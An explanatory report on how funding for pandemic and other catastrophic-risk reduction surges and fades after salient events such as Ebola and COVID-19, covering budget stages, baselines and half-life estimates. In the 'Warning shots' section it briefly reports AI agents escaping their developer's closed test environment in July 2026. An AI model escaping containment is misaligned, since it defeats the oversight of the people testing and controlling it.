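# How funding for catastrophic-risk reduction changes after a visible event

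## What a visible event is and how budgets for a risk work

Funding for catastrophic-risk reduction is the money that governments, international bodies and private donors spend to prevent or prepare for very large disasters, such as pandemics or nuclear war. It often rises after an event has made one of these dangers visible, and often falls again later. Both happened after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, which killed thousands of people within months. A series of commissions urged governments to prepare for the next outbreak, and new institutions followed: a Health Emergencies Programme at the World Health Organization, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which pays for vaccine research, and the World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, an insurance scheme meant to send cash to poor countries early in an outbreak. Jim Yong Kim, then the World Bank's president, later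 told an audience in Oxford that support for the facility had collapsed to just two donors, as the news site Devex reported in *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*. The number of donors shows that support fell, but not by how many dollars.

People who plan around visible events need to know whether funding for a risk rises afterward, how long the rise lasts, and what the money buys. The answers depend a good deal on what they count as an event and which budget figures they use.

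### Salient events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that brings a neglected problem to the attention of people in government. Thomas Birkland made the idea measurable in his 1997 book *After Disaster*. By his definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a definable area or community, or reveals that one could be harmed in the future. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Earthquakes and plane crashes meet all these conditions.

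The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents he studied changed the dominant issues on their field's agenda, but that the effect varied considerably with the type of event and with how the interested groups had organised. Reaching the agenda also does not guarantee that an issue will receive funding.

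Pandemics fit the definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, compared COVID-19 with each part of it. The disease was rare and revealed harm, but it was not sudden. Chinese officials reported the first cluster on 31 December 2019, and the first known community spread in the United States came in late February. The harm was also global rather than concentrated in one area or community. Officials knew about the disease before most of the public did. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, had activated its incident management structure by 7 January 2020, while wide press coverage began only in February and March.

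COVID-19 dominated politics much as a sudden disaster would. The researchers counted mentions of emerging diseases in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say on the floor of Congress, and in the *New York Times*, over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. They estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases (about 1.7 million) was associated with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more newspaper stories. These estimates are based on nine months of pandemic data. The percentages also look like raw coefficients from a model whose coefficients are normally logarithms. If so, the first increase would be about a doubling, and the second would be far larger than 300%. The finding that COVID-19 drew more attention than SARS, Ebola and influenza is more reliable than either percentage.

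DeLeo and colleagues therefore sort events by how fast the cases, or other signs of trouble, accumulate and by how long the effects last.

| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs accumulate gradually** | The small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, which US policymakers mostly ignored | H5N1 avian influenza, which left time to prepare |
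| **Signs accumulate rapidly** | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters and terrorist attacks: sharp attention that soon fades | COVID-19: several openings for new policy, with relief taking up most of them |

A *salient event* is a harmful or nearly harmful event, whether a sudden disaster or a long crisis, that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time and connect with a particular risk. This definition loosens Birkland's requirement of simultaneous discovery, drops his limits on speed and geography, and adds the link to a particular risk. Officials knew about COVID-19 at least a week before the public, and their lead over most Americans was some weeks longer. Although that is a long time in an outbreak, it is short relative to Congress's annual budget cycle. The link to a particular risk matters because money goes to named programmes with specific purposes, so an event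 that frightens everybody but points to no particular danger gives legislators little to fund.

### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is a salient event that reveals a larger danger while leaving time to act on it. An event counts as a warning shot even if no one acts in response.

The March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a clear example of a warning shot. A reactor core partly melted, the plant released little radiation, and the country followed the news for days. The larger danger was a meltdown that breached the containment building, and regulators and operators had years to make one less likely. A warning shot can be worse than it looks at the time, as engineers found in the 1980s when they learned how much of the core had melted.

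Before calling an event a warning shot, we need to name the larger danger it warns of. COVID-19 had killed more than 2.3 million people by early 2021, so if the danger is a pandemic of that kind, it was the catastrophe itself. It was a warning, with time left to prepare, if the danger is an equally contagious but far more lethal virus.

An escape by an AI agent (a program that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision) is a harder case. In July 2026, agents broke out of the closed environment in which their developer was testing them. The direct damage from such an escape may be small, and if the developer keeps quiet, there is no visible event. If the news gets out, people will argue about what the escape reveals. Some will take it as a sign of what a more capable agent could do against its owners' wishes. Others will blame a badly configured network and treat the escape as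 an ordinary computer security problem, and any new money may well go to that field. It is also unclear how much time remains, since that depends on how fast later systems improve, whereas regulators in 1979 could at least list every reactor in the country.

### "Panic and neglect" and the issue-attention cycle

People in global health call what usually follows an outbreak "panic and neglect". Kim told his Oxford audience that what happens every time is "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". The best-known statement of the idea is in *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the World Bank set up after Ebola and Peter Sands, a former bank chief executive, chaired. The group described the world's approach as "throwing money and resources at the problem when a serious outbreak occurs", then failing to fund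 preparedness once news coverage faded. The World Bank's press release for the launch, *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), repeated the phrase in its subtitle. In *Breaking the Cycle of Neglect and Panic*, a speech given after COVID-19 emerged, Murthi (2022), a World Bank vice-president, was still asking how to break the cycle.

Most of these speakers were asking for money, so the phrase should be treated as a claim to check against budgets. Its two halves also concern different kinds of money. The panic is mostly spending on the current outbreak, and the neglect is a lack of spending on the next one. It is therefore not neglect when a government stops paying for field hospitals after the patients have gone home. Low spending doesn't prove a cycle either. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, writing in Think Global Health,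 put all development aid for pandemic preparedness from 1990 to 2021 at $6.5 billion, less than one cent of each dollar of health aid. That total is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show whether spending rose or fell within the period.

The idea is much older than the phrase. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public interest in most American domestic "crises" follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom, which owes more to the public and the media than to any change in real conditions. He gave it five stages:

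1. The pre-problem stage. Conditions are bad, usually worse than they will be once the public takes notice, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic event brings the problem to the public, and people are eager to solve it quickly.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People learn what a solution would take, and support softens.
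4. Gradual decline of public interest.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue passes into what Downs, in a line that Cahn quotes, called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

Downs was writing about attention, and funding need not fall when attention does. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that the agencies and programmes a government sets up while interest is high do not dissolve by themselves when interest fades. They have staff, clients and a reason to defend their work. To test the cycle, Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity did come in peaks, but in the five fields where they could compare the periods before and after a peak decade, including defence, welfare and transport, it was on average 66% greater afterwards.

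Downs had expected something similar, since he thought problems that had been through the cycle kept a higher average level of attention than those the public had yet to discover. Peters and Hogwood measured attention by counting organisations rather than dollars, because a budget can grow for unrelated reasons, such as a rise in the number of people entitled to a benefit. For the same reason, a budget increase that follows an event may not be an effect of it.

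### How money reaches a programme

The sums in news reports after an event can refer to different stages of the budget process. In the United States, the president sends Congress a *request*, which is a proposal without legal force. An *authorisation* is a law that sets up or renews a programme and often names a maximum amount, but for most programmes of this kind it supplies no money. An *appropriation* is a law that provides the money by allowing an agency to sign contracts and award grants up to a stated sum. An *outlay* is the payment itself, which may come years later, when a contractor has built the laboratory or delivered the vaccine.

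Suppose the president requests $150 million for disease surveillance, an authorising law permits $200 million, and Congress appropriates $100 million. The agency then pays out $20 million of that in the first year. A newspaper could call any of these four figures "funding", even though the largest is ten times the smallest.

Most agencies rely on a *base budget*, the amount they receive in the ordinary yearly appropriation. Negotiations for the next year usually start from that amount, so an increase in it has a fair chance of lasting. After an emergency, Congress may also pass a *supplemental appropriation*, which is one-off money outside the yearly budget. It can do so very quickly. The first supplemental for COVID-19, worth $8.3 billion, entered the House of Representatives on 4 March 2020 and became law on 6 March. But nothing automatically replaces this money when it runs out. If a programme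 with a base budget of $100 million receives a $400 million supplemental, and its base is $110 million the next year with no new supplemental, its total funding falls by 78% even though its base grows by 10%.

Donor funding has its own sequence. A *pledge* is a public promise, often made at a conference. A *commitment* is a signed agreement to provide a stated sum, and the *payment*, which aid statisticians call a disbursement, is the transfer. Donors can announce the same money twice or let a promise lapse, so a total of pledges is weak evidence of what anyone received. Outside aid statistics, people use these words loosely. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness urged rich countries to honour "commitments" such as the G7's to support 76 countries and the World Bank's to support at least 25. As described, these are closer to pledges because they specify a number of countries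 rather than a sum of money.

The purpose of the money matters as much as its stage. *Response funding* pays for relief, treatment, repair and containment during and after an event. *Mitigation funding* pays to prevent a future catastrophe or to prepare for one. Specialists in natural hazards use "mitigation" more narrowly. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, applies the word to measures that limit damage, such as building codes and land-use planning, and distinguishes it from prevention. Some spending serves both purposes, such as a vaccine factory that a government builds during a pandemic and keeps afterwards.

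Most early emergency money goes to responding to the event. DeLeo and colleagues reviewed the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress enacted between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a relief act of about $2 trillion. They found that the laws dealt with economic stimulus, testing, care and looser rules for existing programmes, and that none aimed to prevent a similar crisis by changing policies or institutions.

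Mitigation also has running costs. Sands's group estimated that better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in countries with a reasonably good health system. Much of the difficulty is that the money is needed every year. A single grant can build a laboratory or train its first staff, but it leaves only a building if nobody covers the running costs. The group wanted donors to pay for one-off items like these in poorer countries, and the countries themselves to take over the recurring costs wherever possible.

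### Four outcomes

After a salient event, mitigation funding for a risk may rise and then return to about its old level, which is panic and neglect in the strict sense. It may instead rise and settle well above the old level, a pattern called a *ratchet*. The organisational record that Peters and Hogwood compiled fits the ratchet somewhat better, as do some single events. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security worldwide. These changes to laws and institutions make lasting funding more likely but don't show that it lasted.

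Funding may also fail to rise even when attention does. School shootings in the United States regularly get heavy news coverage and attention in Congress, but they seldom change policy because the issue is divisive and each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Researchers who start from famous reforms and work back to the events behind them can easily overlook such cases.

The money may instead go elsewhere. After September 2001, the federal government funded equipment for local fire and police services to use in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some small cities had ample preparedness funds while New York and Washington had too little. Over the same years, according to Birkland, the Federal Emergency Management Agency shifted its focus from natural hazards to terrorism and from mitigation to response, and the country was less able to cope when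 Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Birkland dates the agency's decline to the months before the attacks, and the Bush administration had by then scrapped Project Impact, the agency's main community programme for limiting disaster damage.

COVID-19 may have similarly drawn money away from other health programmes. According to estimates in Think Global Health, aid for malaria was 3.5% lower in 2020 and 2021 than in the two years before, and aid for reproductive and maternal health was 7.5% lower. Falls of that size could have other causes. Total health aid grew in the same period, so a donor looking only at the total would have missed the falls.

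## How to measure a rise and fall in funding

The rise in funding after an event is the difference between what a programme received and what it would have received without the event. Analysts can't observe the second amount, so they have to estimate it, and different estimates can lead to opposite conclusions from the same budget tables. It helps to make the choices below in order, before looking at funding for the years after the event.

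### What to count

The analyst first chooses whose money to follow, which could be one agency, a whole government, all aid donors or a group of foundations. Following too few funders misses money from other sources, but a broad total can hide declines in some of its parts, as total health aid did during COVID-19. The analyst then lists the budget lines that fund work on the risk and uses the same list for every year.

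Two estimates of aid for preparedness show how much the total can depend on which spending is counted. *Follow the money* (Robertson, Graeden and colleagues, 2024) counted over $165 billion of international money for health-security "capacity-building and preparedness" between 2016 and 2022. Only about half of it matched the areas in the standard assessment of a country's readiness, and the rest included HIV, malaria and nutrition programmes. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues, 2023) searched project descriptions for terms such as "pandemic planning" and found $1.8 billion for 2020 and 2021 together.

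How long a rise in funding seems to last depends on whether it is measured when the money is appropriated or when it is paid out. Suppose Congress appropriates $400 million once, and the agency pays out $200 million in the first year, $100 million in the second and $50 million in the third. The rise lasts one year if measured by appropriations, but halves each year if measured by payments. Appropriations are the better record of what legislators decided, while payments better reflect what the field received.

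The next step is to separate spending on mitigation from spending on response. Kraus, Yamey and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring development assistance for health systems strengthening and health security*, read the 2,427 largest health aid activities of 2015, which made up 80% of the money. They estimated that donors spent $1.7 billion on health security that year. About two-thirds paid for responses to individual emergencies, 18% strengthened countries' general ability to handle emergencies, and 15% went to work at the global level. Counting the whole $1.7 billion as preparedness would therefore overstate preparedness spending about threefold.

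Many projects serve both purposes. Where Kraus and colleagues found no budget for a project, they guessed by dividing its money equally among its stated aims. When money can't be reliably divided, calculating the result twice is safer, once counting all of it as mitigation and once counting none.

### Inflation and the baseline

Budgets from different years need to be converted to a single year's prices. If a programme's budget grows from $100 million to $110 million while prices rise by 15%, it can buy about 4% less than before. Micah and colleagues converted their figures to 2021 dollars with a price index for the whole US economy, but Robertson and colleagues reported each year's dollars unadjusted, so the two series cannot go on one chart until both are in the same year's prices.

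The *baseline* is the funding expected without the event. The simplest baseline is the average of several earlier years, but this is too low if funding was already growing. Suppose a programme received 80, 90 and 100 in the three years before an event, then 160 in the first year after it and 150 in the fifth. Measured against the earlier average of 90, funding rose by 70, and 60 of that rise (86%) remained in the fifth year. If funding would have kept growing by 10 a year without the event, the baseline was 110 in the first year and 150 in the fifth, so the rise was 50 and none of it remained by the fifth year.

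Using a single earlier year as the baseline is even riskier. According to UCSF's *study finds donor funds fall short key global health functions* (2015), a university news release, the World Health Organization's budget for outbreaks and crises fell by nearly half, from $469 million, just before Ebola. Measured against the reduced budget, a return to $469 million would look like new money.

Statisticians call the general method an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, write the standard model as

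Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

where Y is the outcome, T is time, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. The first two terms are the old level and trend, which together make the baseline. β₂ is a jump in level after the event, and β₃ is a change in the trend. In their worked example, 59 months of hospital records give an 11% fall in admissions for acute coronary events after Italy banned smoking in public places in 2005.

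The analyst should decide what shape of effect to expect in the budget before seeing the results, because trying shapes until one fits can make chance variation look like a real effect. Other events at the same time may explain the change, so it helps to have a control series, which is a budget line affected by the same economy and politics but which the event should not have affected. A change in how agencies record spending can also look like a change in spending.

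### Surge, retained share and half-life

With a baseline in hand, the *surge* is the peak amount by which funding exceeds it after the event. The *retained share* is the part of the surge still present a stated number of years later. The standard model above has a lasting jump but no spike, so for funding after an event it makes sense to drop the change in trend and add a temporary term:

funding in year t = baseline + s + E × 2^(−t/h)

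Here t is the number of years since the peak, and s is a permanent step, such as an increase in a programme's base budget. E is the temporary excess at the peak, which often comes from supplemental appropriations. The *half-life*, h, is the time this temporary part takes to fall by half. The surge is s + E. The formula describes panic and neglect if s is zero, and a ratchet if s is large.

Take E = 100 a year, h = 2 years and s = 20 a year. Over ten years the temporary part adds

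100 × 2 / ln 2 × (1 − 2^(−10/2)) ≈ 280

and the permanent step adds 20 × 10 = 200. The step is a fifth the size of the spike, yet in a decade it brings in more than two-thirds as much money, and after about 14 years it has brought in more. Someone campaigning after a disaster may therefore do better to win a small increase in the base budget than a much larger one-off sum. (The 280 assumes that spending falls continuously. If 100 is the whole first year's budget and later yearly budgets follow the same curve, the ten budgets add up to about 331.)

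In this example the surge is 120. After five years about 38 of it remains, a retained share of 31%. The whole surge takes 2.6 years to fall by half, which is longer than the temporary part takes, because the permanent part doesn't fall. A quoted half-life therefore depends on whether it refers to the whole surge or only the temporary part.

Estimating the permanent step s and the half-life h requires at least three readings from the peak onward, because many pairs of s and h fit two readings equally well. In the example, funding exceeds the baseline by 120 at the peak, 70 two years later and 45 two years after that. It fell by 50 in the first interval and 25 in the second, so the half-life is two years. If later falls keep halving, they will add up to another 25, which leaves a permanent step of 20.

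Real funding may not follow this exponential curve. The nearest comparison is public attention, and a steady exponential decline often fits that badly. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes earlier work that needed two exponentials, one fast and one slow, to fit the decline in citations of papers and in online attention to songs and films. In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021), mentions of people who had died fitted a constant level plus a burst that faded as a power of time, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If a surge in funding fades this way, a half-life estimated from its first two years will overstate how fast it declines later.

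### Donor health funding around the 2014 Ebola epidemic

The results of a study of aid around the West African epidemic depend heavily on these choices. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) summarises the researchers' own estimates of what donors spent on "global functions", health work that benefits many countries at once. The category covers research on neglected diseases, protection against cross-border threats such as pandemics, and global leadership in health.

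The researchers measured payments rather than pledges, in 2017 dollars, for 2013, 2015 and 2017. Most of the data came from the Creditor Reporting System, the aid database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. A keyword search narrowed the database's 84,011 health projects for those years to 21,172. The researchers then read the descriptions and assigned each relevant project to one main purpose. They excluded projects that only partly served global functions from the main results. They added research spending on neglected diseases from a second database.

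The last column below gives the share of the 2013–2015 rise that was still there in 2017, with 2013 as a flat baseline.

| Measure | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global functions | $5.9bn | $7.3bn | $7.0bn | 79% |
| Global functions, share of donor health funding | 23% | 29% | 24% | 17% |
| Cross-border threats | $1.4bn | $2.5bn | $2.1bn | 64% |
| Epidemic and pandemic preparedness and response | $202m | $1,010m | $478m | 34% |
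| The same, with humanitarian aid | $224m | $1,852m | $623m | 25% |

The 79% and 17% figures differ because total donor health funding grew. It was $25.7 billion in 2013 and $25.5 billion in 2015, then rose to $29.0 billion in 2017. Global functions kept most of their extra dollars, while their share of the total fell nearly to its earlier level. (The 17% is sensitive to rounding, and the dollar totals give about 21%.) If funding for global functions would have grown at the same rate as total health funding without Ebola, the baseline for 2017 was about $6.7 billion, and donors maintained only about a quarter of the surge in dollars.

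The dollar figure better shows how much work the money could pay for, while the share of health aid better shows whether donors had changed their priorities. *Japan's development assistance for health* puts the share that went to cross-border threats at 5.5%, 10.2% and 7.2% for the three years. So 36% of the rise remained in the third year, which suggests that donors' priorities changed a little.

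For pandemic risk, the preparedness and response line matters more than the total. Donors spent about $1.1 billion more on global functions in 2017 than in 2013, but only about $280 million of that increase went to this line. Much of the rest went to areas such as medical research and polio eradication, which donors had reasons to fund even without an Ebola epidemic. The 79% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the rise in pandemic funding lasted. About a third of the rise in the preparedness and response line lasted, or a quarter once we add projects that donors had reported as humanitarian aid.

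Even that line includes both mitigation and response. The researchers interpreted its rise and fall as panic followed by neglect. The figures fit that account, but the fall could also have come entirely from donors no longer paying to treat Ebola patients. If about two-thirds of the 2015 money was emergency response, as Kraus and colleagues found for health security generally, preparedness received roughly $340 million that year. Preparedness spending could then have been higher in 2017, if most of that year's $478 million went to it. This is only an illustration, because the two studies drew their categories differently.

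Three years of data are also too few to estimate a half-life. Funding on the preparedness and response line exceeded its 2013 level by about $808 million in 2015 and $276 million in 2017. If none of the increase was permanent, its half-life was about 1.3 years and it would have almost disappeared within ten years. If $200 million was permanent, the half-life of the rest was about eight months and funding would have settled at double its 2013 level. The data are therefore consistent with either a ratchet or panic and neglect. The study also didn't cover 2014 or 2016, and if funding peaked in one of those years, the retained share was lower than the figure in the table.

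Cochrane EPOC, a group that sets standards for reviews of health-care research, asks for at least three data points before an event and three after it. A study with fewer is an ordinary before-and-after comparison, according to *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects* (2024). The Ebola study has one point before and two after.

It also has no control group. Donors' spending on individual countries' own health needs fell by about $1.6 billion between 2013 and 2015, slightly more than their spending on global functions rose. Donors may have moved money from country needs to global functions, in which case the epidemic affected both and neither can serve as a control for the other.

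The estimates also depend on the method. Schäferhoff, Fewer and colleagues (2015), in *How much donor financing for health is channelled to global versus country-specific*, had earlier put funding for global functions in 2013 at $4.7 billion. This was $1.2 billion less than the newer estimate for the same year, largely because they included less research funding. The difference is almost as large as the whole rise from 2013 to 2015, so combining the older figure for 2013 with the newer one for 2015 would nearly double the apparent rise.

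The study is good evidence that donors spent far more on outbreaks in 2015 than in 2013, and still spent more than twice the 2013 amount in 2017. It is still unclear how much of the rise was for preparedness, and how much of that part was permanent.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is to count pledges as payments. Quirk, Gheorghe and Hauck (2021), in *A systematic examination of international funding flows for Ebola virus and Zika*, compared three funding databases with figures from published articles. One United Nations report put Ebola pledges at over $9 billion, while two other estimates were between $2.6 billion and $3.8 billion. Estimates of total payments for 2014 to 2019 ranged from $2.5 billion to $13.1 billion, although those from the three databases were all between $2.5 billion and $3.2 billion. Total pledges are not always an upper limit on payments. For Zika, the articles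 recorded over $1 billion more in payments than in pledges, perhaps because donors paid without pledging or because nobody recorded the pledges.

Quirk and colleagues suggest that double-counting explains some of these gaps. When a government gives $10 million to an international agency and the agency passes it on to a clinic, counting both payments gives a total of $20 million. Micah and colleagues checked agencies' income statements to count such transfers only once. Money can also move from one category to another without any new spending. In the articles on Zika, 95% of the American contribution went to American agencies and jurisdictions, so much of the apparent foreign aid may have been domestic spending.

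Relabelling is harder to detect. If a ministry renames an existing laboratory programme "pandemic preparedness", the preparedness line will grow even though the laboratory receives no extra money. The best check is whether neighbouring lines shrank by a similar amount at the same time. Total donor health funding did not grow between 2013 and 2015, so most of the growth in global functions could have been a transfer or a change of label. Some donors did find money elsewhere, since the humanitarian projects in the last row of the table were not part of that total.

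Funding in recent years often looks low because the reports have not arrived. When Kraus and colleagues analysed a June 2017 version of the 2015 data, projects worth about $140 million still had no payment recorded. One of the databases that Quirk and colleagues used stopped at 2018 and had only $0.8 million for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo, although a large outbreak began there that year and continued through 2019. An analyst who relied on the end of that series would have concluded that funders were neglecting the outbreak. It is better to leave out the latest year, or mark it as provisional, and to check how much the figures for earlier years grew when the database was next updated.

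The measured change in funding depends on the starting year. The preparedness and response line more than doubled between 2013 and 2017, but fell by just over half from its peak in 2015 to 2017. Measuring from the peak can make the change look like a collapse, and campaigners for more money have an obvious reason to prefer that comparison. The opposite mistake is to start from an unusually bad year, which makes any recovery look like a surge.

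Finally, analysts may credit an event with funding that was already planned. Governments and foundations plan large grants months or years ahead, so some grants announced after an event, including AI safety grants announced after an AI incident, were decided before it. The baseline should include funding planned in budget requests, board minutes and calls for proposals from before the event, even if the first payment came afterwards. If a foundation had planned to give $30 million and gave $50 million after the event, only $20 million can count towards the surge. An event can also save a programme that was about to lose its funding. The budget then stays level, and only someone who knows about the planned cut can see the effect.

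## Why funding rises after an event and why it falls back

How long a surge in funding lasts depends on what caused it. If funding rose because people were frightened, it should fall gradually as they forget. If it rose because a legislature passed a one-off emergency law, it should drop when that money runs out, even if people are still just as frightened. Several causes usually work at once, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

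### Beliefs

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example. Psychologists call this availability bias, and it makes a flood seem more likely just after one has happened. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2014), a study of flood insurance in the United States, provides the best evidence on how long the effect lasts. Ordinary home insurance there excludes floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price, which hardly changes after a flood, so if more people buy a policy then, it is probably because they think another flood is more likely.

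Gallagher followed the number of policies per person in each community from 1990 to 2007, together with every flood large enough for the president to declare a disaster. He estimated

ln(policies per person) = Σ β_τ W_τ + community effect + state-by-year effect + error

where W_τ is 1 if a flood hit the community τ years earlier, and β_τ is roughly the percentage difference in take-up from the year before the flood. The community effect removes permanent differences, such as lying beside a river. The state-by-year effect removes anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

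Compared with the year before the flood, insurance take-up was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after. These are relative increases, so a town with 100 policies per 1,000 people before the flood would have about 109 the year after. Take-up then declined steadily, and after nine years the difference was no longer statistically significant. There was no trend in take-up before the floods, which makes it more likely that the floods caused the rise.

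Most of these communities had decades of flood records and detailed official maps, so residents could learn very little from one more flood. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who update their estimates using fifty years of floods, he could not reproduce the spike and decline. A model in which people forget old floods, or never knew about them, fits better. Migration may explain some of the apparent forgetting, since take-up fell faster in growing communities, which have more newcomers. But counties with high migration did not have a larger jump, so the evidence is mixed. Turnover among legislators and officials could affect budgets in the same way.

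The size and relevance of a flood had little effect on take-up. Floods that cost more per person than the median did not raise take-up more than less costly ones, but the median was only $20, so this comparison is weak evidence about catastrophes. Communities that escaped the flood but shared a television market with flooded ones raised their take-up a third as much as the flooded communities did, whether or not the two had similar flood histories.

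Nine years is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long a frightening event affects private precautions, but government budgets could behave differently. A homeowner can drop an insurance policy by not paying the next bill, whereas a government programme has staff and clients who will defend it.

### Votes

Elected officials have reason to spend on whatever voters reward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, which was mostly direct payments to people such as farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and firefighter training. The regressions controlled for fixed differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

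Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but, on average, didn't respond to preparedness spending. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that an average dollar of preparedness saved more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. If they are right, nearly half of the benefit arrives before the next election or soon after it, so short terms of office can't be the whole explanation.

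They suggest several other reasons. A relief cheque goes to one household, while a levee protects everyone behind it, including people who would have voted the other way. Journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. The president who pays for a levee may leave office before it holds back a flood, and when it does, nobody sees the damage it prevented.

WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a university news article, reports political scientist Michael Bechtel's finding that 3% of federal disaster spending from 1985 to 2010 went to preparedness and 97% to relief. This fits the idea that politicians spend on what voters reward, but it also weakens the test of whether voters reward preparedness, because few could have noticed so little spending and rewarded it.

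Later work challenges the claim that voters don't care. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who concluded that voters are more interested in preparedness than earlier research had suggested and that legislators fail to make use of this. Both findings could be true, because people may favour preparedness when asked about it but not know which politician paid for it when they vote. The study that WashU reports is consistent with this explanation. It attributes opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than to a lack of disaster experience. If so, an event alone won't do much to build support for prevention, because it gives people experience but not necessarily information.

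Given these incentives, an event should lead to a large surge in response funding and a small one in mitigation funding. The COVID-19 laws of 2020 fit this pattern, since none of them aimed to prevent the next pandemic by changing policies or institutions. The $15 estimate shouldn't be applied to pandemics or nuclear war, however, because it comes from floods, storms and similar hazards that recur often enough for researchers to measure the damage avoided.

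### Agendas

Legislatures can deal with only a few subjects at a time. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, Kingdon described three mostly independent streams: the problems people in government notice, the proposals specialists are working on, and the political mood. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three come together and a proposal has a real chance of becoming law. A disaster can open one by making a problem hard to ignore.

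A good programme usually takes longer to write than a policy window stays open. Officials and campaigners therefore tend to attach their existing proposals to the new problem, and money goes to whatever was ready. Kingdon thought that a window could close because people believed they had dealt with the problem, their efforts had failed, the event had passed from view, key officials had left, or nobody had a workable proposal. The first reason means that passing a law can end the attention that produced it, even if the law doesn't provide enough money.

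Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argued that a small group of specialists, agencies and committees usually runs each field of policy and makes only small changes from year to year. Now and then an issue draws wider political attention, and policy changes a great deal at once. They called this *punctuated equilibrium*, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology. In later work they and their colleagues found the same pattern in government budgets. Most yearly changes are small, but very large changes are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

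One explanation is that governments react too little to gradual warnings and then catch up. Suppose the case for a larger surveillance budget grows by 10 points a year, and the government acts only when the total reaches 50. An event that adds 15 points will do nothing in the first year but will set off a large increase in the fourth. The size of an event would then be a poor guide to the size of the funding surge that follows.

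Kingdon's theory explains why new programmes stop appearing once a policy window closes, but not why existing ones would lose money. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts a ratchet, in which the budget stays near its new, higher level and changes only slightly. Neither theory predicts a cycle of panic and neglect unless some other mechanism reduces funding again.

### Budget practice

Funding can fall back because emergency money expires. Congress usually sets a date after which an agency can no longer make new commitments from a supplemental appropriation. Suppose an agency uses $60 million a year of such money to employ disease investigators. To keep them after that date, the agency must include $60 million in its ordinary budget request, the White House must approve the request, and Congress must vote for the money. If any of these steps fails, the investigators lose their jobs, even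 if nobody decided that their work was unnecessary.

Moving emergency money into the base budget is also harder than obtaining it. In years when Congress works under a cap on ordinary spending, money it designates as emergency spending generally doesn't count towards the cap. If $60 million of that money moves into the base budget, it does count, so other programmes have to lose $60 million. Agencies know this and often prefer to spend emergency money on equipment and stockpiles rather than on permanent staff.

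Under this mechanism, appropriations should stay high for one or several years and then drop suddenly. Analysts can often find the date of the drop in the law, so the drop is easier to forecast than a change in public opinion.

### When a disaster uses up the money

*Defocusing disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a working paper published by the London School of Economics in April, sets out a model in which a more destructive climate disaster can bring in less mitigation funding than a milder one. The explanations so far might suggest that it would bring in at least as much. Mitigation here means measures that reduce future climate risk.

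The model has two periods and works as follows:

1. A disaster destroys part of the country's output.
2. The government divides what is left among consumption, reconstruction and mitigation. It wants to be re-elected, so it chooses what the typical swing voter would prefer.
3. Voters treat the disaster as a sign of greater danger ahead, and they overreact to it. This increases their demand for mitigation.
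4. Because people are now poorer, each remaining dollar is worth more to them for other purposes, and reconstruction competes for it. This makes mitigation more costly.
5. Mitigation falls if the fourth step outweighs the third.

In a simplified version, Galanis and colleagues found that mitigation falls when

γδK₀ > βακθψ

The left side is the squeeze on resources. K₀ is the country's capital, δ is the severity of the disaster, and γ measures how fast an extra dollar gains value as people become poorer. The right side is the increase in demand. It depends on how much the government cares about the future (β), how well mitigation reduces the underlying hazard (α), how strongly that hazard affects the probability of a disaster (κ), how much a disaster raises the hazard (ψ), and how much voters overreact (θ). Severity appears only on the left, so a worse disaster is more likely to reduce mitigation.

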